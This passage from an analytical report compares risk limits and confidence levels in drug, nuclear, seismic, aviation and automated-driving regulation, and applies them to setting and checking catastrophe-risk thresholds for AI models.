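where d is the total number of events in both groups. Before the guidance, the FDA's reviewers had 40 events for the drug saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. With 40 events the multiplier is 1.86. Even if patients on saxagliptin had suffered events at exactly the same rate as the others, the upper end would have been above 1.8, and the other two drugs had fewer events still.

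A company planning a trial also has to allow for bad luck. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, the trial needs about

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)²

events, where L is the limit on the ratio. This comes to 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. One trial designed for the first stage, SUSTAIN-6, which tested semaglutide, was indeed to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 122 events take about 6,100 patient-years of observation and 611 take about 30,500.

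The FDA kept the confidence level fixed and tightened the limit as evidence accumulated. A single strict limit would have required companies to collect five times as many events before selling a drug that was probably safe, and with a single loose one, a moderate increase in risk might never have been detected. The drawback of the FDA's approach was that patients could be taking a drug before anyone had ruled out, say, a 50% increase in heart risk. An AI developer could use the same design, with one limit for a small, closely monitored release and a stricter one for general access.

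#### What the trials found

The guidance led companies to collect far more evidence. The later trials of saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events. By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None of the trials showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some of the drugs reduced them. In 2016 the FDA approved an additional use for one of the drugs, empagliflozin, to prevent cardiovascular deaths. It was the first such approval for a type 2 diabetes drug.

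The trials also raised concerns about harms that did not count toward the ratio. Patients taking saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often than those in the comparison group, and patients taking another drug, canagliflozin, had more amputations. The rule prompted trials large enough to reveal these problems, but a drug could meet both limits and still have them.

Another weakness was that companies enrolled many patients who already had heart disease, so that the trials would record enough heart attacks and strokes. Some of the FDA's outside advisers worried that the results might not apply to patients at lower risk. This is a problem of operational profile, because a confidence bound covers the people in the trial, and extending it to other users takes a further argument.

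#### Why the FDA withdrew the guidance

In October 2018, the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 that it should continue to require this evidence for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) also record that a majority wanted to replace the two stages with something simpler. Many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would have required about 256 events by the formula above.

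The FDA went further in March 2020. In FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft of new guidance, the agency withdrew the 2008 document and noted that no trial had found an increased risk of the heart attacks and strokes that had worried it. The draft recommends minimum amounts of exposure to a new drug instead:

- at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more
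- at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65

The original alarm had also faded. A re-examination of a large rosiglitazone trial substantially reduced the FDA's concern about that drug, and by the end of 2015 the agency had removed its special restrictions, according to Turner. (Turner was not neutral. He had told the FDA in 2007 that the pooled analysis deserved no weight.)

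The new requirements specify how much evidence to collect but not how large a risk it must exclude. Suppose the comparison group also has 4,000 patient-years of observation, and both groups have events at the same rate. At 2% a year, there will be about 160 events and the upper end of the interval will be about 1.36. At 0.5% a year, there will be about 40 events and the upper end will be about 1.86. The same exposure can therefore meet the old 1.8 limit comfortably or miss it. The draft deals with this case by case, so a company may have to collect enough events "to exclude a meaningful degree of risk" if a particular concern arises.

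The FDA's decision makes sense if harmful drugs of this type are rare, because each large trial is then unlikely to find one. The frequentist rule did not account for how common harmful drugs are. But eight clean results are limited evidence that they are rare. Even if the eight drugs had been a random sample of all such drugs, the results would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a harmful share above about 31%. The drugs came from just three classes, so a new class might differ. The case for withdrawal therefore also depends on the FDA's ability to spot warning signs in smaller trials.

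### Reactor simulations and the 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers use a criterion called "95/95" when they simulate reactor accidents. US regulations set limits for a reactor that loses its cooling water, such as a maximum temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel. An operator that uses a realistic computer model must allow for uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within these limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* specifies 95% probability at the 95% confidence level for a related requirement about how well water cools the hottest fuel rod.

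The usual method comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Engineers run the simulation n times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the worst result. The chance that at least one run lands in the worst 5% of all possible outcomes is 1 − 0.95^n, which first reaches 0.95 at n = 59. If the hottest of 59 runs is below the temperature limit, the engineers have 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below it too. This is the formula used for WIPP, with 0.95 in place of 0.99.

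A claim about one output takes 59 runs however many inputs are uncertain, which makes the method attractive for slow, complicated models. A joint claim about three outputs, such as temperature and two measures of chemical damage to the tubes, takes 124 runs. The engineers must also fix the number of runs in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if they keep running new batches of 59 until one passes.

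The first 95% is a share of simulated accidents, and the second accounts for the sampling error from running only 59 of them. Neither includes the chance that the accident happens or that the simulation models it incorrectly.

### Earthquakes and the HCLPF measure

Earthquake engineers describe how much shaking a component or a whole plant can withstand with a measure called "high confidence of low probability of failure", or HCLPF. It is the strongest ground motion at which an assessor has 95% confidence that the probability of failure is no more than 5%. In the notation used for risk tolerances, engineers set x to 5% and y to 95%, then solve for the ground motion.

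The standard calculation starts with the median capacity A, the level of shaking that the component has an even chance of surviving. It then uses two measures of spread, β_R for random variation between earthquakes and β_U for the engineer's uncertainty about A.

HCLPF = A × e^(−1.645 × (β_R + β_U))

A pump with a median capacity of 1.0 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), β_R = 0.24 and β_U = 0.32 has an HCLPF capacity of about 0.40 g. If better knowledge reduced β_U to 0.10, the HCLPF capacity would rise to about 0.57 g without any change to the pump.

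This confidence level is closer to a posterior confidence than those for WIPP or reactor simulations, because β_U represents engineers' uncertainty about the equipment. They estimate it from tests, calculations, experience of past earthquakes and judgment, so the 95% does not imply a sample size. For new US reactor designs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the plant as a whole to have an HCLPF capacity of at least 1.67 times the shaking it was designed for. HCLPF capacity does not account for how often such shaking occurs, so it cannot by itself show that a plant meets the commission's safety goals for people living nearby.

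### Confidence levels in IEC 61508

The IEC 61508 standard for computer-based systems limits how often a safety function may fail. At the strictest level, a system that operates only occasionally must average less than one failure per 10,000 demands. The confidence levels appear in various detailed requirements. In the 2010 edition, failure rates for hardware components need at least 70% confidence. If designers use field data to justify having less backup hardware, they must improve the system until they have more than 90% confidence that it meets its target.

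Showing that a constant failure rate is below a given limit takes about two and a half times as much failure-free operation at 95% confidence as at 70%. After a million hours without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the rate is 1.2 failures per million hours at 70% confidence and 3.0 at 95%.

These percentages apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. The standard addresses design mistakes, including most software faults, mainly by prescribing development practices. An annex offers a statistical method, with confidence levels of 95% and 99%, for software that already has a long record of use, but it is guidance, not a requirement. A system can therefore have a precise figure for its hardware even when its software poses the greater danger.

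### What the confidence level covers in each rule

| Rule | Quantity | Limit | Confidence level | What the confidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPP | Chance of a large release in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Error from a limited number of simulations |
| FDA, 2008 | Heart risk relative to a comparison group | 1.8, then 1.3 | 97.5% (upper end of a 95% interval) | Chance variation in trial results |
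| 95/95 | Share of simulated accidents beyond a physical limit | 5% | 95% | Error from a limited number of simulations |
| HCLPF | Chance of failure at a given level of shaking | 5% | 95% | Engineers' uncertainty about the equipment |
| IEC 61508 | Rate of random hardware failures | Depends on the safety level | 70% or 90% | Uncertainty in failure data |

Each rule defines a quantity precisely enough to calculate and comes with a recognized method for doing so. With the same data and assumptions, two competent assessors should reach nearly the same answer, though HCLPF leaves more room for judgment than the others. The AI companies' verbal ratings described earlier lack this property.

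Each rule also assumes a model, and the confidence level does not include the chance that the model is wrong. The FDA's rule depended least on a model, because trials observed real patients and assigned them to groups at random. It still assumed that those patients resembled future users and that the chosen events captured the harm that mattered. WIPP depended most on its models, because nobody could observe 10,000 years of releases before deciding. More simulations would have narrowed the interval around the mean but would not have corrected any wrong inputs. The EPA guarded against bad inputs by conducting its own review, after which it replaced 24 inputs and ordered the whole calculation to be run again.

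## Choosing the harm, the unit of exposure and the limit

Officials chose the limits in these rules, usually by comparing a new risk with one that people already accepted. A limit copied from another industry may be far too strict or too loose for AI if its unit of exposure or the reasoning behind it does not apply.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began setting safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In a 1986 policy statement it adopted two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, gives the two numbers that the Commission uses to judge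 whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Later guidance converts these to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per plant-year, which implies background risks of about 5 in 10,000 a year for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer. The Commission chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason for concern. It added that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant risk, so the figure reflects a judgment about what would reassure those people rather than a measured threshold of danger.

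The first draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, but the final version used 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would occur there. In an average over the larger area, tiny risks to many distant people could have offset a high risk to a plant's neighbors.

These health risks are impractical to calculate routinely for each plant, so the NRC mostly uses the frequencies of two events that come earlier in an accident. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

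In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, defended a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year by working backwards from a target for the whole fleet of about one accident as serious as Three Mile Island every several decades. At 1 in 10,000, 100 reactors would have one such accident per century and 300 would have one about every 33 years. NRC staff chose a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release as the value needed to meet the goal for prompt deaths. That limit matches the goal if an average person within a mile has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release.

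In 1986 the Commission proposed a third figure, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition would make this figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they gave up on it. Travers (2000) warned in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that even the core damage figure could be stricter than the health goals for most plants. AI capability thresholds could likewise be stricter than the risk limit they are based on, or too loose to meet it.

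The NRC uses its goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough overall, not to license individual plants. The 1983 version of the goals excluded sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. No version set a goal for land contamination, although NRC staff later cited the Chernobyl accident as evidence that it could be a major harm. An AI rule could hardly leave out deliberate misuse, even though measuring its risk presents the same difficulty.

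### British bands of tolerability

The UK's Health and Safety Executive uses two boundaries instead of a single goal. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. The upper boundary is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them for the wider benefit of society.

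A risk between the boundaries is "tolerable", meaning that society will live with it to secure a benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control. The operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain in safety (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). For risks to the public, this band covers a hundredfold range, so much of the decision depends on costs and benefits.

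In 1998 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a similar system for the United States, with immediate action above an upper limit, cost-benefit analysis between the limit and the goal, and no action below the goal. Travers recommended against changing the policy, arguing that existing US rules already had a similar structure.

### Aviation's one in a billion

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. European certification guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains how regulators arrived at it:

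1. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours. A new design should do no worse.
3. Nobody could check that total until every system had been analyzed, so regulators assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would be catastrophic. They gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

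Dividing the risk budget among possible failures lets engineers work on one system without waiting for the rest. But people who quote the final number often leave out the division. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al.) converts one in a billion per flight-hour into one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years. That limit applies to each possible failure, so with 100 of them the budget for a whole aircraft is one catastrophe per 1,140 years of continuous flight. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have five such accidents annually and still be within budget. An AI developer that adopted "one in a billion" for a whole model would be using a limit that aviation regulators meant for a single failure, or 1% of the aircraft's budget.

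### The EU's figure for automated driving

A note in the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) suggests, as an example, an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

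This happens to match aviation's budget for system failures, but the aviation figure is for accidents and the driving figure is for deaths. If an air accident kills all 150 people on board, the aviation budget allows 150 times as many deaths per vehicle-hour. The risk to any one person on board is about 1 in 10 million per hour in both cases. Which comparison matters depends on whether the rule is meant to protect each passenger or to limit total deaths.

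### Individual risk and mass deaths

The risk analyst Chauncey Starr distinguished individual risk from societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) summarizes the modern usage, in which *individual risk* is one person's annual probability of death and *societal risk* is the probability of an event that kills many people.

For AI, the same risk to each individual could mean very different risks to society. Suppose a technology gives each of 8 billion people a 1-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people will die annually. If everybody dies together or nobody does, the same individual risk is a 1-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction. The British boundary for individual risk would put both cases at the edge of "broadly acceptable", which is a good reason not to use individual risk alone for catastrophes.

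Regulators often handle societal risk with a line on a graph that plots the frequency of accidents against the number of people killed. The British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed an early version for reactors in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of deaths. A typical line has the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C sets the overall strictness, and a determines how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it must be 100 times rarer.

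The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites uses C = 0.001 and a = 2. It allows accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. With a = 1 and the same limit for 10 or more deaths, the limit for 1,000 or more would be once in 10 million years. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Holding AI to "the standards of other industries" therefore still requires choosing among limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

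There is no consensus on how much extra weight large accidents deserve. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild adjustment to give operators an incentive to prevent catastrophes. It raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The argument against extra weight is that 1,000 deaths are equally bad whether they happen together or separately. The argument for it seems strongest when an event could destroy the institutions that people need to recover, and especially for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

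These lines cannot simply be extended to extinction. For 8 billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives an annual limit of about 1 in 60 billion trillion, and even the less strict version with a = 1 gives about 1 in 80 trillion. No evidence could show that a risk is that low, so an extinction limit needs its own justification.

Some harms do not fit on the graph. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes large-scale discrimination and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among intolerable risks. Discrimination may build up through millions of small decisions, so a limit on its rate makes more sense than a limit on the chance of one disaster. An "unwelcome" change in values is too vague for either kind of limit unless somebody defines what would count as one.

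### Dividing an annual limit

Suppose that a government accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that AI enables an attack killing at least 1,000 people. The figure is only an illustration, and it is looser than any in the range that Koessler and colleagues found. Suppose also that there are 10 developers with 5 models each, and that each model receives a million requests a year that could contribute to such an attack. Equal division gives these limits:

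| Unit of exposure | Divided by | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, per year | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| One developer, per year | 10 developers | 1 in 100,000 |
| One model, per year | 5 models | 1 in 500,000 |
| One relevant request | 1 million requests | 1 in 500 billion |

No developer could test a model on enough requests to check the last figure directly. But it is a limit on attacks, and most harmful answers presumably don't lead to one. If 1 in a million harmful answers led to an attack, the model could give a harmful answer to 1 in 500,000 relevant requests and stay within the limit. If 1 in 10,000 did, it could give one to only 1 in 50 million. The test result that a model must achieve therefore depends heavily on the risk model.

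Dividing a risk tolerance equally is simple but probably wasteful. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can "spend" on different capabilities, giving more to those with greater benefits. For example, a developer might accept more risk from coding ability than from biology. In 1985, the NRC's advisers supported capping any single issue at about 10% of any safety objective. Such a cap also leaves room for dangers that nobody has listed.

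Regulators can also merge budgets. In 2016, US regulators replaced separate limits for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch with one total, which lets an operator offset a higher risk of one kind with a lower risk of another. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists the current rules, which combine a total of 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public with a limit of 1 in a million for the most endangered individual. The individual limit prevents an operator from concentrating the whole risk on a few people.

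Someone also has to keep track of the total risk. If ten developers each have a limit of 1 in 100,000 and ten more enter the market with the same limit, the risk to society doubles even though every company complies. Keeping the total fixed would mean shrinking the existing companies' shares, which they would presumably resist. Aviation has not solved this problem either, since its limit per flight-hour allows more accidents as traffic grows.

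### Added risk and the rising baseline

Many AI developers judge *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that the practice is growing but that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance. The approach is appealing because a developer can control only the risk its own model adds. A model that repeats dangerous information already available in a library, for example, adds little.

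The trouble starts when the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose that the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 before any of them exist, and that each new model may raise it by up to 10% of its current level. Every model in the series can pass:

risk after n models = 1/10,000 × 1.1^n

After 25 models the annual risk is about 1 in 920, and after 50 it is about 1 in 85. A rule that kept the original baseline and counted all the models together would limit their total increase to 10%, so the risk would never exceed 1.1 in 10,000.

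The risk a model adds also depends on the order of release. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to release adds all the risk, and the second can truthfully say that its model adds almost none because the same dangerous capabilities are already available. Each company then has a reason to wait for the other to release, or to use a careless rival's model as its baseline.

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not pose more risk than the existing state of the art. This works reasonably well when a new train replaces an old one. It suits AI less well because new models are often used alongside old ones, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights.

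The NRC has a better way to combine the two approaches. It lets a plant with a low core damage frequency propose changes that add some risk, but a plant already above 1 in 10,000 per year should propose only changes that do not raise that frequency. An AI regulator could likewise allow small increases until the total risk reached a ceiling. This requires an estimate of the total, which a developer who considers only marginal risk does not have to make.

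### Limits proposed for AI catastrophes

The strictest well-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

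Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the US NRC's figure for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Russia and France do use 1 in 10 million, as he does, but for a large release of radioactivity. Starting from the NRC's figure, the same reasoning would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But extinction is surely more than 10 to 100 times as bad as a meltdown, so Russell's second step seems lenient. His figure is better read as an informed intuition than as a derivation.

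The gap also depends on the period over which the risk is spread. The same interview quotes AI executives' estimates of catastrophic risk, including 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but these are not annual figures. A 10% risk spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times Russell's looser limit. Spread over a decade, it is about a million times that limit. The executives' estimates are guesses, but they would have to be far too high for the actual risk to meet either version of the limit.

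In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, a supporter of pausing AI development proposed a much looser limit. Given the benefits of AI, he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. One commenter called this "wild" because it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths per model among people alive today. Another defended weighing the risk against the benefits, since AI might reduce other threats that also put enormous numbers of lives at risk. Setting the limit per model is the weaker part of the proposal, because the total risk grows with each release. Twenty such models would bring a total risk of about 1 in 500, and a single one would carry as much risk as Russell's annual limit allows over 10,000 years.

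Campos and colleagues give examples of limits for smaller harms, such as a 10% annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another, which they call fictional, is a 1% annual chance of more than $500 million in economic damage. Both are illustrations of how to write a limit, not recommendations.

Touzet and colleagues argue that for some harms the probability "*must* be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. They point out that other industries also demand guarantees that do not rest on probabilities. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. But such a guarantee covers one specified failure and does not make a crash impossible. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can currently verify advanced AI systems to this standard. Until somebody can, a limit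 of zero would in practice ban any system that might cause those harms, which some people would welcome.

### Who should choose, and whether benefits should count

AI companies know the most about their systems and can revise a limit quickly. In many places, no regulator has set one. But the companies profit from deployment while other people bear much of the risk. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that, without a limit accepted by society, AI developers have used safety engineering terms for thresholds that nobody can verify.

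Governments usually set risk thresholds in other dangerous industries, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Campos and colleagues want regulators eventually to set them for AI through a democratic process. But governments may not be impartial, since many want powerful AI for economic or military reasons. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

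The argument for counting benefits is that refusing a technology can also cause harm. The NRC's advisers compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution they estimated would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed that nuclear plants should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. Because both sources provide the same benefit, electricity, measuring deaths per kilowatt-hour made them easy to compare. AI has no equally natural unit, because an hour of medical research is worth more than an hour of spam generation.

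*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to extinction. It considers a planner who compares a future with transformative AI, worth W_A if all goes well and zero if humanity dies out at once, with a future without it, worth W_0. In the simplest case, the highest extinction risk that the planner will accept is

1 − W_0 / W_A

If AI made the future 25% more valuable, the planner would accept a 20% chance of extinction. Faster economic growth raises the acceptable risk, while greater risk aversion greatly lowers it because extra wealth then adds less to the value of the future. Even if AI made the future only 1% more valuable, the planner would accept a risk of about 1%, which is a million times Russell's looser annual limit.

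Most people would probably not accept that conclusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 1-in-10 risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A passenger can refuse to board, but everyone would be exposed to an extinction risk from AI, including people who expect to gain little from it. The planner's calculation also compares having AI with never having it. If waiting ten years would make AI much safer, the benefit to weigh against the risk is only what people would lose by waiting, so the acceptable risk is much smaller.

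The British approach is a reasonable compromise. Benefits can justify a risk in the middle band, but they cannot justify one above the upper boundary outside exceptional circumstances. For AI, a public body could set that boundary for each severe harm. For risks below that boundary, developers would have to show that the benefits were worth the remaining risk.

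## Choosing the confidence level

A rule that limits risk must specify which estimate of the risk has to fall below the limit. An assessor who is unsure of the true risk p has a curve of possible values, which can be reduced to one number in several ways. The *median* is the value that p is equally likely to be above or below. The *mean risk* is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the assessor gives each one. An upper percentile, such as the 95th, is a value that the assessor is 95% sure p does not exceed. The criterion P(p ≤ x) ≥ 95% is therefore a rule on the 95th percentile, and setting the confidence level y to 50% would make it a rule on the median.

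The choice can decide whether a system passes. In a slide presentation, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis showed a curve for US power reactors based on one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. Its mean is 2.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years and its 95th percentile is 7.8. The median of a curve with this shape is about 1.8. With a limit of 2 per 10,000, the reactors would pass a rule on the median and fail one on the mean. With a limit of 5, they would pass on the mean and fail on the 95th percentile. (Apostolakis considered the calculation itself invalid, because major changes followed the accident and the old record does not describe current reactors.)

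### Why the US nuclear regulator chose the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make this choice for its safety goals. Its advisory committee recommended means over medians in September 1982, according to a later letter from the committee to the NRC. The Commission began a two-year trial of the goals in 1983 and discussed the question in NUREG-0880 under the heading "Mean, Median, Confidence".

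During the trial, staff compared the goals with a few past regulatory decisions. According to the NRC's history, the two generally agreed, but the result depended partly on how one treated the uncertainties. In 1985 the committee asked for more attention to a *mean* core-melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In August 1986 the Commission adopted means for its two goals on deaths. Its policy statement said that means were customary in cost-benefit analysis and were the correct figures for comparing risks of death.

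Both reasons rest on the fact that the mean risks of individual plants sum to the mean total risk, which is not generally true of medians. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 90% chance of being almost perfectly safe and a 10% chance of averaging one accident per 100 years. Each plant's median risk is close to zero, and so is the sum of the medians. But each plant's mean risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, so the country should expect about one accident per decade.

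Choosing the mean did not settle how to handle uncertainty. In March 1986 the committee complained that it saw no appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decisions. The Commission agreed that it still had to quantify and understand them, especially where nobody had experience of severe accidents. Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the goals accounted for uncertainty only implicitly, through the mean. NRC staff wanted the policy to make clear that safety decisions must also consider doubts about the models and about whatever an analysis has left out. A mean reflects those doubts only if analysts include them in the probability distribution used to calculate it, and the 95% rule for the WIPP waste repository has the same limitation.

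### How high the mean can be

In the early 1990s, British regulators had a claim about a system's risk, stated with some confidence, and needed a single figure to use in a larger calculation.

The software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because higher reliability could be claimed for a simpler hardware backup. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people seemed to reason that they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

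Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor will say only that p is no higher than x with confidence y. The worst curve that fits this statement puts all of the probability y exactly at x, and the remaining 1 − y at p = 1, a system that always fails. Therefore

mean risk ≤ xy + (1 − y)

With 99% confidence in a limit of one in a million, the mean risk can be as high as 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the risk exceeds the limit, so tightening the limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

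It was unclear how confident the Sizewell assessors were. If they were 99% confident that the probability of failure was no higher than 1 in 10,000, the mean could still have been just over 1 in 100, about ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the regulators accepted. To guarantee a mean no higher than 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs either 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure or 99.9% confidence that the system has no faults at all.

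The doubt, 1 − y, can never be larger than the mean the assessor wants to guarantee. A mean of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence in a limit stricter than that mean. Bloomfield and colleagues thought experts were unlikely to express that much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

### Lowering the bound with a ceiling or a record of use

The bound is so high because it allows for a system that fails every time. If an assessor can show that p cannot exceed some ceiling M, it falls to

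mean risk ≤ xy + M(1 − y)

Bloomfield and colleagues mention someone who is sure that an estimate is off by at most a factor of 100, though they consider this harder to defend. If that person were 99% confident that the risk is no more than one in a million, the upper limit M would be 1 in 10,000 and the mean would be at most about 2 in a million.

For a chatbot, usage records might justify a ceiling on the harm rate. If only 1 in 1,000 requests concerns biology, the rate of biological harm per request cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, even if the model answers all of them harmfully. The mean is then at most about 11 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million without the ceiling.

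The ceiling has to be almost certain, though. A 1-in-10,000 chance that it is wrong, perhaps because a new group of users arrives, could alone raise the mean by as much as 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit.

A record of successful use also lowers the bound, and at first it does so quickly, because a system that nearly always fails would soon reveal itself. Bishop and colleagues calculate the highest possible mean for an assessor who starts with a given confidence that p is below 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) and then sees a run of demands without a failure:

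| Demands without failure | Highest mean, starting at 90% confidence | Highest mean, starting at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

When y is high and the number of demands n is large, their result is close to x + 0.37(1 − y)/n. An assessor with 99% confidence in one in a million would therefore need about 3,700 failure-free, representative tests to bring the highest possible mean down to 2 in a million. That is far fewer than it would take to establish one in a million by testing alone, because the assessor starts with 99% confidence. That confidence has to come from other evidence, and for most AI systems it is hard to see what would justify it.

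In this calculation the worst-case mean never falls below the original claim of 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the worst case sets p to exactly 0.0005 whenever the claim is true. The mean can fall lower if the assessor gives some initial probability to the system having no faults. With 99% confidence in the claim, including a 50% chance of no faults, 1,000 demands without a failure lower the worst-case mean to 0.00019. Assigning some probability to perfection may be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it seems much less reasonable for a large language model.

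### A lognormal example

Real assessors usually believe something about the values above x, so their mean is lower than the bound. Reactor safety studies often use a *lognormal* curve, in which the logarithm of the risk follows the familiar bell shape. It suits small risks because it excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. If R is the 95th percentile divided by the median, then

σ = ln R / 1.645 and mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

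where σ measures the spread. The table shows four assessors whose median is one in a million and who differ only in how uncertain they are. All risks are in failures per million.

| R | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Confidence that p is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 96% |

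A rule on the median would treat all four rows alike, which is a strong reason not to use one. In the first three rows, the 95th percentile is above the mean, so a 95% rule is stricter than a rule that applies the same limit to the mean. In the last row, the mean is above the 95th percentile. With a limit of 1,000 per million, that assessor could approve the system under the 95% rule even though the mean is 1.7 times the limit.

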